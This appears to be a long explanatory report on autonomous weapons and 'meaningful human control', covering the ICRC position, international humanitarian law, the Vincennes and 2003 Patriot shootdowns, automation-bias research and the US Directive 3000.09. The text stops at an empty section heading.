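# Meaningful human control over weapons and the Red Cross position on unpredictable autonomous weapons

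## What autonomous weapons are and what the law asks of an attacker

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy has used since 1980 to defend its ships against incoming missiles. More than twenty other states have since adopted it. The Phalanx can search for and track targets, evaluate the threat, fire and check whether it has hit, all without any action by its operator. Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) expects this to change because machine learning and better sensors allow a weapon to recognise more kinds of target in more kinds of surroundings.

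Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about whether to allow autonomous weapons, and on what terms. Much of the argument is about "meaningful human control", which means enough human involvement in a use of force for legal compliance and moral responsibility. People who use the phrase disagree about what it requires. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others.

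### One strike, from launch to impact

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and attacks radars. It is a loitering munition, which means that it flies over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the strike.

Before launch, people decide which category of object the weapon will attack, what signs it will use to recognise one, and how certain a match must be. *Target Selection by Machines*, a Lieber Institute commentary published at the US military academy at West Point, lists setting that level of certainty among the tasks that always fall to humans. These choices produce a target profile, the generalised set of sensor readings that triggers a strike. For the Harpy, the profile is a library of the signals that known hostile radars emit. The crew then picks an operating area and launches the weapon. After activation,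 the weapon needs no further human action to select and strike a target.

While the Harpy flies over the area, its receiver picks up transmissions and its software compares each one with the library. If a signal matches, the weapon attacks the source without a person confirming that this particular radar is the right target; otherwise it keeps searching. Other autonomous weapons work the same way with other sensors, which may register heat, movement, shape, weight or sound. According to the ICRC's 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the technology can be quite crude and need not include artificial intelligence.

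Suppose that five enemy radars stand in the Harpy's area. The crew knows what sort of thing the weapon will strike. It does not know which of the five will be switched on, at what minute the strike will come or on which hillside, and it may not know that a sixth transmitter with a similar signal stands next to a clinic. For the ICRC this ignorance is the root of the legal difficulty. Someone who cannot tell what will trigger a strike has to judge beforehand every strike that could occur, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. (Lawyers dispute whether all those strikes make up one attack or many, and whether a judgement made at activation is enough.)

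People still do some of the choosing when they use an autonomous weapon. Sari compares the weapon's task with target selection in NATO doctrine, where staff begin with a large pool of candidates and narrow it in stages, applying political, military and legal criteria. A weapon like the Harpy takes over the end of that process by finding members of a category that people have already chosen. The practical question is therefore which parts of the selection people keep.

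### Drones, missiles and software that are not autonomous weapons

Many drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot watches the camera feed, picks the target and fires. An autopilot that flies the drone home does not change this, since the definition concerns only selecting targets and applying force to them.

Guided missiles are harder to classify. The American HARM missile homes on radar emissions, much as the Harpy does. When a pilot fires it at one particular radar, however, a person has selected the target and the seeker only improves the aim. The United States calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Classification depends on how a weapon is used as well as on its hardware. Sari notes that a homing missile begins to resemble an autonomous weapon when it is released to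 acquire any member of a class of targets within a search area. The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the body of states that has met on the subject in Geneva since 2017, drew a similar line in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, he distinguished systems directed at a particular formation that the attackers themselves have identified from systems that determine what to engage within a class of targets. Only the second kind falls within the states' working description of an autonomous weapon.

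A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or other options to a person, who decides. Project Maven, an American programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Such software applies no force itself. At least one human decision comes between its output and an explosion, although Sari concedes that in some cases the person may do little more than confirm what the software proposes.

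The ICRC considers a mine that explodes when a person or vehicle comes near to be a rudimentary autonomous weapon, because the victim sets it off and nobody chooses that victim. Many states in the Geneva talks leave mines out because an existing treaty already regulates them, and Sari adds that a mine typically reacts to a stimulus without choosing between possible targets. The classification has some bearing on the wider dispute because the ICRC treats the history of mine treaties as a precedent for autonomous weapons.

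A common shorthand describes a person's role in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, such as the pilot of a remotely operated drone, the system cannot strike until that person approves. A human on the loop, such as the supervisor of a Phalanx, watches a system that strikes by itself and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and strikes targets with nobody in a position to intervene. Weapons with a human on the loop still count as autonomous because the supervisor can veto a strike but does not choose its target. According to the ICRC, almost all of today's autonomous weapons have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. The shorthand does not indicate whether that person has the time and information to judge what the machine is doing.

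### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, and most are also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. These duties fall on people. A machine can carry out technical steps, but it has no legal obligations, and nobody can prosecute it.

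The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A gunner may fire at a tank but not at the civilian bus behind it. Soldiers who surrender, or who are defenceless because of their wounds, are also protected. This protection is hard to write into a target profile. The ICRC points out that a soldier who puts down his weapon to raise his hands and one who is about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor readings.

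Proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. The attacker must compare the expected civilian harm with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. For example, a commander must not bring down an inhabited apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof.

Precautions in attack are the practical steps for applying the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, give warning when circumstances permit, and break off the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed. For example, a crew must call off a strike on a convoy if it learns that the convoy is carrying refugees.

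Each of these rules depends on the circumstances at a particular place and time. The harm to civilians depends on who is nearby, and the value of destroying a radar may be high during an air raid and low a day later. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know the exact target or the time of the strike, and so cannot weigh that harm against that value in specific terms. In the ICRC's view, a technical safeguard such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty of precaution. The law may require the attacker to use a different weapon if one is feasible and would let a person intervene before the strike.

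The difficulty is more serious for some targets than for others. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military objectives by nature, because they are inherently military. Other objects can become military objectives and later lose that status. A hill can qualify by its location, a hotel by its use while troops sleep there, and a bridge by its purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. A submarine that is a military objective when the weapon is activated will very probably still be one an hour later, and its sonar signature differs from that of a merchant ship. But a utility truck that carried soldiers in the morning may carry a fleeing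 family in the afternoon, with no change in its shape. Objects that are military by nature therefore leave much less to guesswork, although destroying them must still offer a military advantage at the time.

### Indiscriminate weapons, indiscriminate attacks and legal review

The law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which a soldier can commit even with a lawful weapon.

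Suppose an autonomous weapon's target profile describes a certain enemy troop carrier. In a desert with no civilian traffic, its user may have good reason to expect that it will strike only troop carriers. If he activates the same weapon beside a road where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, he commits an indiscriminate attack through his choice of where to use it.

A weapon's software might keep learning after launch, so that no one can predict what will trigger it. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to blind firing and considers the weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature. Its test is whether people can use the weapon lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances. A weapon that would harm no civilians over an empty stretch of ocean does not pass on that basis alone, unless that is the only setting in which anyone expects to use it. The outcome may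 therefore depend heavily on which circumstances a state declares to be normal.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by states in the Group of Governmental Experts, has one paragraph against inherently indiscriminate weapons and another against using a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit in the circumstances. The prohibition the ICRC seeks would cover both situations, because either a weapon's design or the way people use it can make it unpredictable.

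Legal review is meant to catch unlawful weapons before they reach the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can do this only if they can foresee how the weapon will behave. The ICRC holds that the state must review the weapon again if a later software change affects what it selects or strikes, a requirement that is hard to meet for a system that keeps learning in the field.

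Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article binds only parties to the protocol. Turkey, which is not a party, told the Group in September 2026 that it accepted the Group's wording on reviews on the understanding that each state conducts them according to its own obligations. The ICRC considers reviews essential but insufficient, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires and so may reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

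### Who interprets the law, and who can change it

The ICRC, founded in 1863, initiated the Geneva Conventions, and its mission includes promoting and strengthening IHL. Governments, courts and scholars give weight to its readings of the law. Sari disputes its view of when an attacker must verify a target, but still cites its study of customary law as authority for the duty itself. The ICRC also introduced the idea that selecting and attacking targets are the "critical functions" of a weapon, and the Group adopted it.

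The ICRC's legal opinions do not bind states. States make treaties, and customary law grows out of what states do and accept as law. The position paper presents many of its conclusions as "the ICRC's view" and acknowledges that states hold others. When the ICRC calls for a prohibition of unpredictable autonomous weapons, it is asking governments to adopt a rule. It also maintains that much of the rule follows from law they have already accepted, though governments are free to contest that claim.

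The main forum for the request has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular types of weapon, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties hold a review conference every five years and decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. A month later, the review conference gave the Group two more years to develop one and left its legal form open (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC could do little more than say that it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

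Critics say states use the consensus rule to obstruct progress, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on those states. The rule also affects the wording of texts that do pass. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the Group's text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Yet Russia, which sees no need for new prohibitions, welcomed the Group's report at the same meeting. A majority vote in another forum might produce a stricter text, but states that opposed it could decline to join.

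Lawyers and governments remain divided on three questions that underlie the diplomacy. The first is whether control means approving each strike, being able to stop one, or understanding the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do. The second is when a weapon becomes unpredictable, given that nobody can foresee any weapon's effects exactly. The third is whether people must exercise control over every attack or can build it in beforehand, through the weapon's design and limits on its use.

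## How well people supervise automated weapons: air defence since 1988 and later experiments

The power to stop a strike has a longer record in practice than the other things people mean by control, because supervisors of air-defence weapons have had it since the 1980s. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Official inquiries into these mistaken shootings were detailed enough to show what the people in charge knew and did.

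### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

Air-defence systems follow much the same steps, which *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes in a study of twenty-eight systems. Radars detect an object, and software works out its course and speed, then compares this track with approved engagement zones and known flight paths. Some systems also send an electronic query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. If there are several threats, the software ranks them. The system then launches a missile or fires a gun.

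The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, which differ at the last step. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires if the operator does nothing, though the operator can halt the engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight.

Air defence operators have little time to decide. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), Iraq's Al Samoud missile has a flight time of three to four minutes and its Al Hussein missile six to seven, and the defenders must detect, classify and intercept the missile within that time. Close-in weapons such as the Phalanx leave less time. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report, cited by Bode and Watts, described people accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds.

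In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley reports learning from one of the contractor's engineers that the rules behind the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard. This was an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nothing friendly was likely to be flying. The Patriot works lower down, among airliners and allied jets. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning that they cope badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews did use it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to direct. After the war, the Army was confident in automatic mode and cut its crews' training and experience level.

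### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The times below are in Greenwich time and the distances in nautical miles.

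| Time | The airliner, according to the ship's tapes | The crew of the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Takes off; appears on radar 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Open a track on the new contact |
| 06:50 | Climbs, transmitting a civilian transponder code | Pick up a momentary military code and announce an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | Closes to 28 miles | Tell their superiors that they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
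| 06:52 | Passes 20 miles and climbs through 10,000 feet | Repeat their radio warnings; the captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | Passes 15 miles, still climbing | Hear one of their number report that it is descending; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | Is at 13,500 feet and 8 miles away when the missiles strike | Launch two missiles |

All 290 people on board died. The captain turned the firing key himself, so this was not an autonomous strike. The ship's Aegis combat system accurately tracked a normal commercial flight that climbed throughout and stayed inside its assigned air corridor, but the people in the ship's combat information centre came to believe the aircraft was a diving fighter.

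The operator who sent the IFF query had set his equipment to the distance of Bandar Abbas and had to move the setting by hand to follow the airliner. He probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there instead. From then on, most of the team took the airliner for an F-14, although one officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. In the last minute, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, although his own console would have shown it climbing steadily. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom the investigators consulted suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, meaning that a person convinced that an attack is under way may misperceive data that contradict it.

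The captain depended on others to catch the mistake because he was busy with the gunboats and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time. His senior air-warfare officer could have read the altitude on the console in front of him, but passed on the shouted reports without looking. The officer testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." The captain had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision.

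Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft had come from a military airfield during a battle, was heading straight for the ship and had ignored repeated warnings. Both concluded that the captain had acted reasonably given what he had been told, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named an officer whom the investigators faulted for not verifying what he passed to the captain. The Defense Secretary nonetheless had an administrative censure withdrawn.

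These judgements of blame come from the government whose ship fired, and its investigators had neither the wreckage nor the flight recorder. The central finding is better supported, because the ship's own tapes contradict what its crew reported. Based on this finding, Crowe recommended new displays that would separate crucial information from the rest and show whether a contact was climbing or descending. He also pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify a type of aircraft, which was left to human judgement.

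### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 22 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. The software of a Patriot air defence system misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. With about one minute to decide, they accepted the identification and fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

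The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover every such missile in the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. The board also faulted Patriot crew training, which taught people to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

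American investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report. The case counts against the hope that a human decision before each shot will suffice, because the person who decided had almost nothing to go on except the classification on the screen.

Commanders responded by keeping the Patriots in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again. Later in the war, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic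 mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. An interceptor launched, and its seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

An Army board concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this hindsight. In his view, the safeguard failed because the automatic mode gave a supervisor few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping or triggering it.

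*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, roughly 4,000 for every enemy missile that the Patriots engaged. At that ratio even a very accurate classifier is dangerous, because mistaking one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile would produce about as many false alarms as true ones.

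Operators could have allowed for this weakness only if they had known about it. Operational tests before the war had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but training and procedures did not reflect this, and crews practised routines. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and their skill at tracking everything else in the air had deteriorated. The Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training.

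The shootings did not breach the rule of distinction, which protects civilians, because the victims were servicemen on the same side. But following that rule requires the same task, telling a lawful target from everything else, and the Patriot's classification would have been no more reliable for an airliner that fit the same broad criteria.

### Experiments on automation bias

General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the war, asked Hawley's laboratory how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had already been studying a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person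 follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made something like an error of commission, but they had no access to most of the contradicting evidence.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both kinds of error in a laboratory experiment, which they reported in 1999 in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students did a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and others with only the instruments. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and they did worse at monitoring than students without it. They also followed its recommendations when these were wrong, even though the recommendations contradicted their training and fully reliable gauges. In 2004, Mary Cummings described the same bias among people who used a computer's recommendations to redirect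 simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked who is most prone to automation bias. They ran a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults. Respondents had to identify aircraft with the help of a decision aid. The experimenters varied whether the aid was a human or an AI system and whether they described it as highly competent or less so.

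The relation between knowledge of AI and trust in it was nonlinear. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice even when they should have taken it, a tendency called algorithm aversion. People with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most experience. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the described competence of the aid also mattered.

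If this pattern holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to a weapon's software could be worse than none, because they might learn enough to trust the system but not enough to doubt it. The Patriot crews look like an example, but the analogy is imperfect. Horowitz and Kahn measured general familiarity with AI, whereas a Patriot operator needs to know the specific ways in which one system fails. A soldier with a computer science degree might not know that the Patriot confuses aircraft with missiles.

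Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying the public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, and that there is no reason to expect them to judge differently from the public. This is plausible for recognising an aircraft, but less so for doing it under operational conditions, since no survey respondent sits through a night shift, fears an incoming warhead or has an instructor who rewards quick firing. Student experiments have the same limitation, but the experimenter can give the aid to some people and withhold it from others, and so can show that the aid itself causes the errors. Large public samples also show how results differ between people and countries.

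Inquiries into military accidents have the realism that the other two sources lack, but they cover only failures. Nobody convenes a board when a supervisor doubts a wrong classification and lets an airliner pass, so the inquiries cannot be used to estimate how often the veto works. Together, the three sources support the claim that automation bias is real and affects several kinds of people, including trained crews in combat. They do not provide an error rate that could be applied to a new weapon, or to software that proposes targets to analysts, as Israel's has done in Gaza.

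### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that the harm goes beyond the accidents. They catalogued the automated features of twenty-eight air-defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated, and followed their upgrades. They used a system's reaction time and the number of targets it can track or engage at once as rough measures of the pressure on operators. They also examined four cases in detail: the shootdowns by the Vincennes and by Patriots in Iraq, and those of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020.

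Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, a role they call minimal but impossibly complex. They find that human control has become "meaningless" in two ways. In particular engagements, speed and complexity prevent people from deliberating, and over decades, each new task delegated to the machine has narrowed what human control involves. Because states went on using the systems, this reduced role came to look normal. Bode and Watts call this an emerging norm, an understanding of what is appropriate that nobody announced or negotiated. It could undercut the talks in Geneva if diplomats agree on demanding wording but existing practice determines how it is interpreted.

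People seem to have come to regard such supervision as enough. A British defence minister told Parliament in 2014 that every release of weapons by his country's forces involved a human decision, and he included the Phalanx because a person has to authorise it to fire. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to stay within meaningful human control. It reasoned that they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people and allow a human override.

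Those reasons carry some weight for a gun that fires at objects approaching a warship at missile speed, because it has few innocent things to hit and its supervisor has less to judge. They apply much less well to a Patriot when the sky is full of allied aircraft. Bode and Watts argue persuasively that the presence of an override proves little, but their evidence for a norm is more circumstantial. A catalogue of features can show what machines are able to do without showing what governments consider acceptable, and four failures are a selective sample of four decades of use.

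The response to the Patriot shootings also fits the thesis imperfectly. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, and for new software, displays and training to make it possible. After the second shooting, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017, so the standard rose in this respect. Bode and Watts acknowledge some changes in operating practice but maintain that these changes did not lead anyone to reconsider whether adding more automation was a good idea.

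### What automation saves, and what supervision needs

One argument for automatic fire is that people who insist on handling each decision may be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against such attacks and warns that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much. In 2003 the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas assigned to them. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and no attacking missile killed anyone in the coalition forces. Hawley thinks the Air Force's restriction effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to request permission, although by luck no more came after the restriction.

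The MIT slides compare two errors. A missed missile could kill thousands, while a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. The calculation here uses 1,000 and 10 deaths, and assumes that an interceptor always destroys its target. If p is the probability that a track is a missile, holding fire leads to 1,000p expected deaths and firing leads to 10(1 − p). Firing is therefore less deadly whenever p exceeds about 1 per cent. If the aircraft is an airliner carrying 290 people, the threshold rises to about 22 per cent. This helps to explain why sensible officers left the automatic mode on, and why a setting that is defensible on an empty battlefield is reckless near a civilian air route. The result depends on the inputs, however, and few conventional missiles would kill a thousand people.

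People also make grave errors with little help from automation. The crew of the Vincennes had accurate data but acted on a belief that contradicted it. In the Iraq war, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site, though this time there were no casualties. A fair assessment would compare people with and without automation in the same surroundings, which the inquiries did not do. They do, however, undermine the assumption that adding a person to a machine removes the machine's errors, because a person whose only information is the machine's conclusion will tend to repeat its mistakes.

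The usual remedy is better training and displays. The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that it had modified the Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. Training now includes situations like those of 2003, and instructors teach crews to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved operators to other posts before they became proficient. The same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. The reforms go in a sensible direction, but there is little evidence here that they have solved the problem.

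Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful human supervision. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They must know enough about the situation around them. They must also be able to scrutinise the machine's choice rather than simply trust it, and to abort if necessary. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not fully meet any of these conditions. The ICRC's demand for human supervision with a means to intervene or deactivate would secure the option to abort, but that option is of little use to operators who don't understand the system or the situation well enough to scrutinise its choices.

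Hawley puts more of the burden on the organisation, which has to accept that the system is fallible, let trust develop through experience with particular situations, and build expertise with hard cases instead of drills. It also has to test prototypes with real operators early, while designers can still change them. Most military programmes leave such testing until the design is almost finished. Even with these measures, Hawley doubts that people can do the job reliably. He argues that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to stay watchful over a machine that is nearly always right, and that the person at the console may be little more than "a warm body".

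Bode and Watts nevertheless regard the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use as the decisive part of control, more important than choices made during research and development. The Tornado inquiry gives some reason to doubt this. Its board thought the criteria in the Patriot's computer should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Planners could also have routed returning aircraft with the positions of the Patriot batteries in mind. These were human decisions about whom the weapon might hit, and the people responsible for them had far longer than a minute to decide.

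## How the phrase "meaningful human control" arose, 2012 to 2016

Until late 2012, no government had a public policy on who should make decisions for autonomous weapons, or how. The United States issued the first that November, calling for human "judgment". Five months later, a small British group proposed "meaningful human control" instead, and diplomats have argued over the two expressions since.

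### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, binds the American armed forces and the officials who buy their weapons. It came out two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published a report on the subject, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

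Most of the directive covers how to achieve this. Testers have to establish that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else break off or prompt a person for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. If engineers later change the software, they must retest it to make sure the safety features still work.

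Some weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the forces receive them. A loitering munition like the Harpy would need this approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided they do not select humans as targets. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirements of the senior review, except the legal review.

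The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports have often said it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, corrects this mistake. The directive also does not require anyone to approve each target. Its standard applies to what a weapon's design allows, so an officer could in principle use a compliant weapon carelessly, though a separate clause requires users to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive does not cover mines or cyber operations, and it does not specify what level of judgement is appropriate for each weapon.

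Early readers disagreed about whether the directive amounted to restraint. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took it as a presumption that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons, subject to some guidelines. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, commended the Pentagon for barring autonomous weapons that had not gone through its approval procedure. Both descriptions are accurate. How much the procedure restrains depends on how often senior officials refuse approval, and the directive contains no test that a weapon with some human involvement would clearly fail.

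### The 2023 revision and the one ordered in 2026

Neither the minor amendment in 2017 nor the full revision of January 2023 changed the standard. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) mainly changed the surrounding provisions.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other operational constraints |
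| Aim of testing | To ensure that the weapon works as anticipated | To provide sufficient confidence that it does |
| Artificial intelligence | No separate rules | Five ethical principles, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and craft locally | Also some networked defences away from the base they protect, and weapons defending uncrewed craft |
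| Later modifications | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the weapon differs substantially |

The limit on area is an improvement, because the harm to civilians depends on who is near the weapon as well as on how long it runs, but the wider exemptions work against it. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the lack of major change, regretting that the Pentagon had kept the ambiguous 2012 standard without clarifying it.

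The United States is preparing a third version of the directive. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that haste would cut testing short or curtail the judgement of commanders and operators, and asked the Pentagon how it would prevent this (Gallego 2026). The 90 days ran out in early September, but late that month the United States was still revising the text, according to RBC-Ukraine's *США і Росія домоглися, щоб людина не перевіряла обрані ШІ військові цілі*, which relays a Washington Post report.

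Congress may write the standard into law before the Pentagon revises it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* explains that a Senate committee's defence bill would require appropriate levels of human judgment, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither bill had become law by 17 November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills would lapse on 3 January 2027.

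Even a statute might change little if it repeated the 2012 wording. In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. An administration that considered monitoring the appropriate level of judgement could adopt such systems without changing the 2012 sentence.

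### A British group asks what control means

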